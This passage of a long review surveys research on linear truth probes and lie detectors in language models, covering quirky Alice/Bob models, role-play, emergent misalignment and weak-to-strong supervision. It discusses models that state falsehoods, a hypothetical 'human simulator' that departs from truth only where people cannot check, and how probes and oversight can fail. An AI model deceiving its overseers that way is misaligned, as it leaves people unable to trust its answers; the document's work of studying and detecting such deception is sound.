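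Fine-tuning also weakened the transfer to sycophancy. In the pretrained versions of the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth, excluding ethics, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy. After the models were trained further as chat assistants, it was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. Training meant to make answers more acceptable therefore seems to have made one kind of false answer harder for a fact probe to detect.

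The general direction also seems less involved in the model's behaviour than the specialised ones. Ying and colleagues added directions to the 8-billion-parameter model's activations as it answered 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

Incidental wording can affect a probe's direction as much as subject matter does. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions for a different concept, whether a model seems to be undergoing a test. Directions from the same pair of prompt wordings but different examples had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings of the same contrast had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. Truth directions may have the same problem because they often come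 from the same calculation, a difference of means between two sets of texts, but Noël did not test them.

### Labels that the model may not share

All these probes take their labels from human knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that human labels are a poor substitute for what the model knows. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have come across Bissau. Training on the label "false" then rewards the probe for using any feature that matches the researchers' labels, even though the model has no view on the statement.

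Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested how probes handle a model's ignorance by using statements about invented places, drugs and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They used 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Standard two-class probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even with an added procedure that let them abstain. A probe with separate directions for true, false and neither did better and transferred better between topics. Its directions for true and false were not exact opposites, so representing truth as a single line from false to true may be too simple.

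A probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks what a labeller would say should both be undecided about Staakess. The standard probes' confident verdicts suggest, as their failures on negated statements did, that they were relying partly on something else. However, invented names may be an imperfect test of how probes handle a model's ignorance, because a model might treat a strange string of letters differently from a real town it has never read about.

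In the Bissau example, the model knows less than the labeller. Latent superhuman knowledge is the reverse case, and it is harder to study. Researchers can make sure a model lacks knowledge by asking about a made-up city, but they have no similar way to produce a fact that the model knows and nobody else does.

### Whether the probe adds anything to the answer

A probe that reads the right answer is of little use if the model's output already gives it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared a probe with the output of a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of open models. They asked the model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time. A linear probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training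 data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

Most of this apparent hidden knowledge was available without a probe. Before a model produces a token, it computes a raw score for each possible token. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for NO from the score for YES, and this margin had an AUROC of 0.887 with no training. The margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model always answered YES. Replacing the cut-off of zero with a single fitted value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

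The probe's advantage over the margin shrank as the models grew:

| Model | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Advantage of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

Gekhman and colleagues, who also compared against output probabilities, found a much larger gap on factual questions. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks, models and measures. But they show that the size of "hidden knowledge" depends heavily on the setting.

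Villuri and colleagues also checked whether their probe was only detecting implausible sentences. When they removed the premises and showed the model only the conclusion, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817, and 0.933 on conclusions they had falsified by negation. The signal did depend on the premises when the false conclusion reused the same words in swapped roles. In those cases, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

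Probes did worse when the models had to write the conclusions themselves. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe on its activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.818, while ten features of the visible text, such as length and formatting, reached 0.947. Any experiment that probes a model's own free-form answers, as the TriviaQA filter does, needs a baseline that uses such text features.

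The labels in the logic task are correct by construction, but a careful person would agree with all of them, so the task can't distinguish truth from belief either. We also can't infer from the small advantage at 8 billion parameters what would happen on divergence questions. On those questions, training may have rewarded the model for an answer that people find convincing, and the output margin might follow that answer instead of the truth.

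### Popular belief and expert belief

Questions about common misconceptions separate truth from one kind of human belief, because a probe that tracked popular belief would score a myth as true, while a probe that tracked truth would score it as false. Such questions typically ask whether ostriches bury their heads in the sand or whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The best-known collection is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions according to *TriEval* (2026). *CHORD* (2026) describes each question as having a list of correct answers and a list of incorrect ones, many of them fluent, familiar falsehoods. Marks and Tegmark left such intentionally misleading material out of their data.

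Misconceptions have their own likelihood problem, since a myth that people often repeat is probable text. Style can also give the answer away. The true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial, so a probe might score well by detecting the word "no". *Judging by the Cover* (2026) is an attempt to remove such cues. Its instructions for rewriting a false answer require a fixed number of negations and hedges, but the answer must still assert a myth that people hold. These rewrites are easy to get wrong, and one denied that ostriches bury their heads, which made the supposedly false answer true.

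The table shows what four ideal probes would do on different kinds of test.

| Test | Tracks likely text | Tracks popular belief | Tracks expert belief | Tracks truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | right | right | right | right |
| The same statements with "not" | mostly wrong | right | right | right |
| Professional exam questions | unclear | no view on many | right | right |
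| Common misconceptions | often wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Questions that experts get wrong | unclear | usually wrong or no view | wrong | right |

TruthfulQA belongs in the fourth row, where the last two columns are the same because people wrote the answer key, and the best available source for it is what well-informed people believe. If the experts were wrong about one of the 817 questions, the key would probably be wrong too. Truth is still aliased with the labeller's belief, but that belief now comes from experts rather than ordinary people.

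Levinstein and Herrmann anticipated this difficulty. They argued that better training sets can eliminate some rival properties, but that eliminating all of them would require sentences that nobody can label reliably. The fifth row consists of such sentences, and none of the experiments above tests a probe on them.

Experiments on ordinary statements indicate that a linear probe can read something close to truth from capable models on questions that people can answer. Word association and the probability of the wording can't fully explain this. The exam results also make it unlikely that the probe is reading what a typical person would believe, but they don't show whether its output would match the model's judgment or the experts' if the two disagreed.

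## Models made to voice beliefs that conflict with what they know

To test whether a probe follows the truth or somebody's belief, researchers need questions on which the two differ and to which they know the answer. Questions that experts get wrong meet only the first condition. So researchers have taken questions that people can answer and got models to give answers that conflict with what the models know. Some do this by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it answers wrongly in certain contexts. Others ask the model to play a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther.

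### Alice's answers and Bob's

Mallen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and gave each question a correct label and a second label based on a rule that makes a systematic and somewhat plausible mistake. In the addition set, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 25 + 41 = 76 counts as true and 25 + 41 = 66 counts as false. In the capitals set, the most populous city in a region counts as its capital.

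They then fine-tuned eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters separately on each of the 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Prompts containing the name "Alice" came with the correct labels, and prompts containing "Bob" came with the faulty ones. Each model therefore answers the same question in two ways, depending on the name.

In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. This imitates the situation of a person who can label only easy questions, on which the model is honest, and who wants answers to hard ones, on which it may not be. The researchers defined difficulty by a rule for each set of questions, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum, so, as they warn, "hard" doesn't mean hard for people.

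In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is the same as the answer the model is about to give, as on the ally trials of Jayabahu's game. Bob's prompts can distinguish a probe that tracks the correct answer from one that has learned to predict the model's output, because the second would give Bob's answers.

To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues used the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between a weak floor and a strong ceiling that a method closes:

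PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's own labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. Both use the last layer, and the score is always agreement with the truth. On hard questions the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, a logistic regression on the activations for both possible answers, had a PGR of 0.75. Its AUROC was therefore

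0.53 + 0.75 × (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.785, or about 0.79.

A probe that repeated Bob's mistakes would have scored around 0.53. When Mallen and colleagues kept the difficulty the same and changed only the name, the PGR was 0.89. So more than half of the shortfall seems to come from the jump to harder questions.

PGR becomes unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close together. On the capitals set, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93 because the models had barely learned Bob's rule. The best method's PGR there was −1.03, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, only slightly below the floor. Mallen and colleagues therefore averaged the AUROCs over all the sets before calculating the ratio.

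*Did you lie?* (2026), an evaluation of lie detectors, repeats the warning that in experiments like this one, a model trained to state a falsehood may no longer hold the true belief. One result is evidence against this here. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels directly on Bob's prompts, its AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. Nearly all the information was still present while the model answered as Bob. The probe trained on Alice's easy questions missed some of it because of what it had learned from its training data.

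### Why middle layers work better

Probes on the first layers found little signal of any kind. Probes on middle layers usually still tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers were less predictable and sometimes matched the model's output.

A likely explanation is that the last layers prepare the next token, so the answer that goes with the name is a strong signal there, and in Alice's prompts it always matches the truth. In the middle layers, the model may have worked out whether the sum is right but not yet converted this into the answer that Alice or Bob would give. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes also switched from the truth to the prescribed answer well past the middle of the network.

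Someone using the method in practice would have no correct labels for Bob's prompts, so they could not try every layer and keep the best. Mallen and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the trusted data, which is to use the earliest layer whose probe has at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing on held-out questions like those used for training. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so if the best layer's AUROC is 0.90, its advantage is 0.40, and the rule selects the first layer that reaches 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88.

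They also ran the experiment in reverse, training probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and testing them in Alice's. These probes tended to keep giving Bob's answers rather than switch to the model's correct output. Both answers were therefore available in the activations whichever name appeared, and the training labels determined which one the probe read. This helps elicitation if the labels are right, but if the labeller makes the same mistakes as Bob, the result would be a probe for those mistakes.

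### Why the questions are ones people can answer

Mallen and colleagues did not use questions that human experts cannot answer because, they write, "we would have no source of ground truth against which to measure progress." Instead, they used a version of sandwiching, an approach in which the experimenters hold back knowledge from the method under test and use it only for scoring.

These experiments differ from the real problem in how the model acquired its knowledge. Fine-tuning gave the quirky models correct labels, in Alice's prompts, for the kinds of question on which the probes were later tested. Nobody could supply such labels for questions beyond human ability. The models were also small by current standards, and Mallen and colleagues note that the models generally couldn't produce output that people would find hard to evaluate. The PGR did rise with the capability of the base model,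 which is somewhat encouraging.

The quirky model also has a truthful mode, which other models might lack. The name Alice turns this mode on, so probes trained on Alice's prompts learn from its activations. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead answer every question with a single process that doesn't track truth but departs from it only on questions that people can't check. The human simulator is such a process. A probe on that kind of model would have no truthful mode to learn from, and every easy question would train it on the process whose errors it was meant to avoid.

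They also doubt that a model keeps every character's beliefs available all the time, since its activations have limited room. They find it implausible, for example, that a model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows in most contexts. Their own models had only two characters to track and learned both in the same round of fine-tuning.

### Characters who are wrong about the world

Models with no such training also distinguish what a character believes from what is true. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports experiments with stories whose main character may hold a false belief. In two models of about 7 billion parameters, separate linear probes could read the character's belief and the belief of a reader who knows the whole story. The reader's belief was generally easier to read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the representation of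 the reader's belief is fairly stable, while that of the character's belief changes with prompt details that should not matter.

Sturgeon and colleagues studied how a truth probe behaves when the model itself plays someone with false beliefs. Their 15 main characters were ten historical figures, including Darwin and Thucydides, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have accepted (era-believed) and 120 that the character would have rejected (era-false). Both kinds are false, so a difference in truth can't explain a difference in their probe scores.

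The researchers put models into character in several ways, including a descriptive prompt and fine-tuning on 300 answers written in the character's voice. To compare models, they rescaled each probe so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After the fine-tuning, the probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave an average score of 0.43 to false statements that people believed in the character's era, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true then and are still true.

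Fine-tuning raised the truth score by only 0.05, to 0.43, a level that looks like half-belief. The model had scored these statements at about 0.38 before it took on any character, perhaps because a discarded scientific theory sounds more plausible than an ordinary falsehood. So the fine-tuning changed what the model said far more than it changed the truth score. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the fine-tuned model defended the falsehoods believed in its character's era only 14% of the time.

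Deeper training had larger effects. Sturgeon and colleagues also used Open Character Training, which trains a model at length on a written description of a character's worldview. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful text, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. The table gives their results for the Llama model.

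| Training | Rise in truth score of the relevant falsehoods | Defends them when challenged | Reasons from them on a later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

For emergent misalignment, the relevant falsehoods were denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The probe's scores for false statements about simple facts rose by only 0.01. Yet the misaligned models also defended such statements at high rates, insisting on claims that the probe still scored as false. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that neither behaviour nor probes should be trusted alone.

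Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after training was 0.58, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each retrained model. As a check, they also scored the misaligned model with the original probe. The rise for atrocity denial was 0.48 instead of 0.29, so refitting did not cause the shift.

These results matter for any probe meant to detect what a model takes to be true, because if further training shifts the model's own truth signal, an accurate probe's readings will shift with it. Training that rewarded a model for sharing its raters' views might, in principle, shift the signal towards those views, although Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test this.

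Even shallow role-play changed the truth score. Taking on a character lowered the scores of false statements in general, but it lowered those of falsehoods believed in the character's era much less. Some of this difference came from the added text alone. When the researchers replaced the biographical questions and answers used to evoke a character in the prompt with encyclopedia-style facts of similar length, roughly two-fifths of the difference remained.

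### Eight probes and a flat-earther

Sturgeon and colleagues placed the false statements in the user's part of the conversation, so the models weren't voicing them. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on falsehoods that models produced themselves. They wrote prompts for 15 characters, five from the present (such as a flat-earther), five from fiction (such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books) and five from history (such as a Victorian who blames cholera on foul air). For each of 1,486 questions, they collected two answers from each of three models, a correct one as an ordinary assistant and a false one in character, for a total of 8,916 responses.

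They deliberately define a lie broadly, as a response that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. A model playing a flat-earther at the user's request isn't deceiving anyone in the usual sense, so a probe built to detect deception might reasonably not flag it. They justify the definition by arguing that the user receives the same misinformation either way.

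They first scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it. Most earlier probes did well, but every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe that only detected the prompt would get a perfect score. In a second condition, they therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt.

The second condition is hard for a different reason. After a flat-earther prompt, the true answer is less likely text than the false one, and it also departs from the role the prompt assigned. A probe that had learned to detect likely or obedient text would prefer the falsehood. Von Klinski and colleagues built three further tests to examine these possible confusions one at a time:

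- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains a long quiz in which false answers earn points and true ones earn none. By the final question, the model finds the false answer more probable in every case.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt states that the model is playing Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The candidate answers are 42 and 13.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13) and the false one as [11], so only the false answer follows the instruction.

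The table gives each probe's AUROC for telling true answers from false ones in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The second row is a version of the first that von Klinski and colleagues adapted to chat. The other nine rows are eight earlier probes and their new one.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
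| Short true and false facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "be honest" or "be untruthful" | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Scenes with a motive to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
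| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: facts plus forced-opposite answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

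Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. On compliance, all but one scored below 0.5, so they ranked false answers that followed instructions above true answers that did not. The exception, the probe built from "Are you being deceptive?", failed on persona belief, where it ranked all the character's false answers above every true one.

The steep drops in the second column aren't simply due to text that the model would not have written. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe's AUROC rose from 0.328 to 0.991, even though the false answers did not fit that prompt.

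### Nora's belief and the model's

The persona-belief test comes closest to showing whether a probe tracks the truth or one person's opinion, because the two conflict. The chat-format probe's AUROC was 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Google's Gemma 3 and 1.000 on the newer Gemma 4. The same training statements and fitting method produced a probe that tracked Nora's opinion on one model and the correct arithmetic on another.

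We would expect this from the earlier toy network, which has a truth signal and a labeller signal, if the relative strength of the two signals differs between models.

The new probe is also trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and the symbols of chemical elements. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the prompt says always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labeled "true" because it is correct, even though it disobeys the instruction and has less than 1% probability. In this part of the training data, the true answer is unlikely and disobeys the instruction, so the probe can't rely on likelihood or obedience to identify truth.

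Both changes contributed to the improvement. Reading activations at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last word, raised the original probe's AUROC under the characters' own prompts from 0.628 to 0.900. Adding the forced-opposite questions raised it to 0.98 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. It also raised the persona-belief score from 0.791 to 1.000, even though the added questions don't refer to anyone's beliefs. Perhaps Nora's opinion and an instruction to answer wrongly both activate some signal for the answer that the context favours.

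Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that success on the three tests is partly by design, since they chose the training data to remove the confusions that the tests measure. The result with both answers after a character prompt is more independent evidence, because the training data contained no characters. In that setting, the new probe's average AUROC was at least 0.900 on each of three models. It did worst on fictional characters, with an AUROC of only 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that models may entangle facts about richly described fictional worlds with facts about the real one.

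The three tests also don't catch every unrelated property that can affect a probe's scores. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three with scores of at least 0.990, yet its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The probe must have been responding to some other property, which nobody has identified.

### True according to what has just been said

A probe may also track what the surrounding text implies. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how much a truth probe's output for a statement depends on the sentences before it. One of their items asks when New York has its shortest days. The preceding sentences say that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, so they support the answer "December" and conflict with "June".

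They trained probes on answers without such premises and then tested them with the premises added. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the logistic regression probe gave answers an average probability of 0.50 without premises. With premises, it gave an average of 0.78 to answers that followed from them and 0.24 to answers that contradicted them. A sensible reader would also raise or lower the probability in this way.

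But replacing the premises with irrelevant text also changed this probe's outputs. Schouten and colleagues substituted random characters or unrelated sentences and measured the resulting change as a multiple of the genuine premises' effect, with 0 as the ideal value. The value was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences, so the irrelevant text affected the probe about as much as the genuine premises did. Training the probe on answers with the premises present reduced the values to 0.52 and 0.58.

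They also shifted the activations of the premises along the truth direction in a 13-billion-parameter model, without changing the text. Marking a premise as less true lowered the probability of conclusions that follow from it by at most about ten percentage points. This is evidence that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences. A comparison of two versions of OLMo, an open model, suggests that training as an assistant may affect what the direction represents. In its later layers, the assistant version responded more to whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. It seems to take earlier assertions at face value, even when they conflict with its own assessment.

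Long conversations can reverse a truth probe's ranking, which complicates the finding that role-play is shallow. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few reversed answers. A probe fitted without that prompt then ranked false answers above true ones. They then fitted a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples with correct labels, much like the forced-opposite questions of von Klinski and colleagues.

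Even the improved probe reversed on some questions, ranking false answers above true ones. In one conversation, the model starts by describing the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The probe's scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same, but its ranking reversed on questions about chakras, and the model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

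Lampinen and colleagues think the model was role-playing and that its beliefs had not changed. In a scripted argument between two AI systems over whether they were conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Asking the model for a science-fiction story, where the pretence was explicit, changed the scores very little. But if the model's knowledge stayed the same while the probe's answers reversed, the probe was tracking something else, perhaps what counts as correct for the current speaker.

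Von Klinski and colleagues tested the same Gemma model as Lampinen and colleagues, with a similar training technique, and their probe mostly stayed accurate on the subjects their characters were wrong about. The two studies probed different tokens and asked different questions. Von Klinski and colleagues asked a single question after a short prompt, while Lampinen and colleagues used conversations of many turns. Probes on a persona that emerges gradually in a long conversation remain largely untested.

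### Bob's errors and the labellers' errors

Models can represent a false belief and the corresponding truth at the same time, and a linear probe can tell them apart. If a model had only one signal for "the answer to give here", the probes of Mallen and colleagues could not have recovered the truth while the model was answering as Bob. This makes it more plausible that a model could hold its own answer alongside a representation of what its labellers think. In these experiments, though, the labellers are never wrong.

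| Setting | Who holds the false belief | How the model learned of the belief | What the labellers believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | Bob | fine-tuning on Bob's answers | the truth |
| Historical role-play | Darwin and others | its original training data | the truth |
| Arithmetic test | Nora | a sentence in the prompt | the truth |
| Knowledge beyond experts | the labellers | inference from human writing and feedback | the falsehood |

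The cases in the first three rows can be handled as in Jayabahu's game, by adding correctly labelled examples where the character is wrong. The case in the last row can't, for the reason given there.

The labellers' belief may also be harder than Nora's to separate from whatever a truth probe detects, because the views of well-informed people appear throughout a model's pretraining text and the feedback that turns it into an assistant. Nora's opinion appears in one sentence and has no bearing on the model's other work. This difference would matter less if, as suggested earlier, the signal for a labeller's opinion is weak when a model reads a plain statement.

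The way von Klinski and colleagues chose their questions shows how this kind of experiment excludes the case in the last row. To be sure that the model knew the right answer, they discarded every question on which its ordinary answers disagreed with the accepted one. This is a sound way to remove the model's mistakes, but it would also have removed any question on which the model was right and the accepted answer was wrong.

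## Training on easy or flawed labels and testing on harder questions

The probes that found the right answer despite Bob's or Nora's mistakes were trained only on correct labels. People supervising a model that knows more than they do can count on correct labels only for the easier questions.

Researchers imitate the problem of supervising a superhuman AI by weakening the supervision on purpose. In weak-to-strong generalization, a small model stands in for the human and labels the training data, with some mistakes, and a larger model trained on those labels stands in for the superhuman AI. In easy-to-hard generalization, the labels are correct but cover only easy questions, and harder questions stand in for the ones people can't answer. In both cases, the researchers keep the true answers for scoring. Most of these experiments fine-tune a whole model, but the results also bear on probes,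 because fitting a probe is a very light form of training on labels.

### A small model as the teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known version in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new questions, and then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to measure what the student could do with perfect supervision.

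They scored the student by performance gap recovered (PGR), the fraction it closed of the gap between the small model's accuracy and that of the copy trained on correct labels. They tried this on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
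|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | falls |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never over 20% | roughly constant |

The students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, which is surprising because they were rewarded for copying the supervisors. Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited data would copy perfectly and have a PGR of zero, so something must be limiting the copying. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theories: the student has more capacity than the supervisor, it is trained with heavier or different regularization (penalties that discourage complicated fits), or it stops training before it learns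 the supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues saw signs of the last explanation. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first and then fell before the end of its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language datasets. But finding that moment requires the true labels, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

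They found a similar pattern when they left both models unchanged and trained only linear probes on the last layer. On some of the language datasets, probes fitted with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the student on weak labels and then fitting a probe with correct labels gave 78%. So fine-tuning on weak labels made the right answer easier for a linear probe to read, although the probe still needed correct labels to find it.

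### Letting the student disagree

The most successful method on the language datasets was an auxiliary confidence loss, which lets the student keep its own answer when it is confident:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

CE is cross-entropy, the penalty that logistic regression uses. The student gives question x a probability f(x) of "yes", and the weak supervisor gives it f_w(x). f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction converted to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues set t so that half of each batch of questions counted as "yes". They raised the weight α from 0 to its maximum (0.75 for the largest students) over the first fifth of training.

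The formula is equivalent to training on a blend of two labels. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the target becomes

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825

and the student can keep its answer almost unchanged. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

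The loss strengthens whatever answer the student already favours. On these datasets, a large student usually favours the right answer. If a model instead favoured the answer a person would give, the loss would strengthen that answer.

### Random and systematic mistakes

How much a student copies a labeler's mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose two people each label 1,000 statements, half of them true, with 90% accuracy. The first person's 100 mistakes are scattered at random. The second person gets every statement about drug interactions wrong, labeling 50 true ones false and 50 false ones true.

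The earlier toy network has one activation for truth and one for the verdict it predicts the labeller will give, each now +1 or −1. It can't predict the first person's slips, so it always predicts that this person will be right, and the two activations always match. It does predict that the second person will get the drug statements wrong, so on those statements the activations have opposite signs.

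We can now fit a difference-in-means probe to each person's labels. Each person labelled 500 statements true, of which 450 are true and 50 are false, so the truth activation averages (450 − 50) / 500 = 0.8 over those statements. It averages −0.8 over the statements labelled false, so its weight is 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6. The labeller activation also gets a weight of 1.6 for the first person. For the second person, it matches every label, so its weight is 1 − (−1) = 2.

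| Labeller | Accuracy of labels | Probe weights (truth, labeller) | Score on a true statement about drugs | Accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 10% at random | 90% | (1.6, 1.6) | 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 | 100% |
| Wrong on every drug statement | 90% | (1.6, 2.0) | 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4 | 90% |

The first labeller's random mistakes average out, so the probe ends up more accurate than the labeller. The second labeller's systematic mistakes do not average out. Difference-in-means would recover the truth from the second labeller's labels only if the truth signal were at least 12% larger than the labeller signal. Logistic regression with a light penalty would do worse, because the labeller activation separates the labels perfectly and would get almost all the weight. Collecting more labels from the second labeller would not correct the error.

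Burns and colleagues ran a similar comparison with linear probes on SciQ, a set of science questions. In one version, the supervisor was a probe limited to some of the student's activations, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student hardly improved on it. In another, they randomly flipped correct labels until they were only as accurate as the first supervisor's, and the student did much better than its labels. They also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor limited to 300 activations. The student was then about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

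Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version for students that learn linearly under squared error. For the simplest such student,

student's error = error it would make with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

The student filters out supervisor errors that it can't represent. In one example, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent.

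Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data isn't enough to determine which case holds. They construct two situations with the same questions, supervisor outputs and students. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor in one situation and does worse in the other. A modest number of correct labels can resolve the ambiguity, as in Jayabahu's game, but not on questions that people get wrong. The proofs don't cover full fine-tuning of a neural network, which isn't linear in the labels.

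A supervisor's mistakes can also become more harmful when the mix of questions changes. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, illustrate this with pictures of cows, usually in pastures, and camels, usually in deserts. A weak teacher partly relies on the background to tell them apart. A student with enough weak labels always improves on its teacher if unusual backgrounds are equally common in both sets of pictures. If they are more or less common in the student's pictures than in the teacher's, the student's gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it may fail to improve even with unlimited weak labels. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about.

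People supervising a superhuman model would face a shift between training and test questions, since the questions they can label are not a random sample of the questions they want answered. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, report that under such shifts plain weak-to-strong training often leaves the student worse than its supervisors. They got better results by having the student learn how much weight to give each of several weak models. But *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a reason to expect limits to this approach, because mixing biased original data with biased weak labels doesn't in general lead to the right answer, however much data there is.

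### How a small model differs from a human labeller

Burns and colleagues list two main ways their setup differs from people supervising a superhuman model. They also caution more broadly that future models may learn in ways that today's models don't.

The first difference is that imitating people may be much easier for a future model than imitating a small model was for the students in these experiments. A language model learns by predicting human writing, including its errors, but it gets no comparable training in predicting GPT-2's errors. The students may have ended up closer to direct translators than to human simulators partly because they were so bad at simulating their supervisor.

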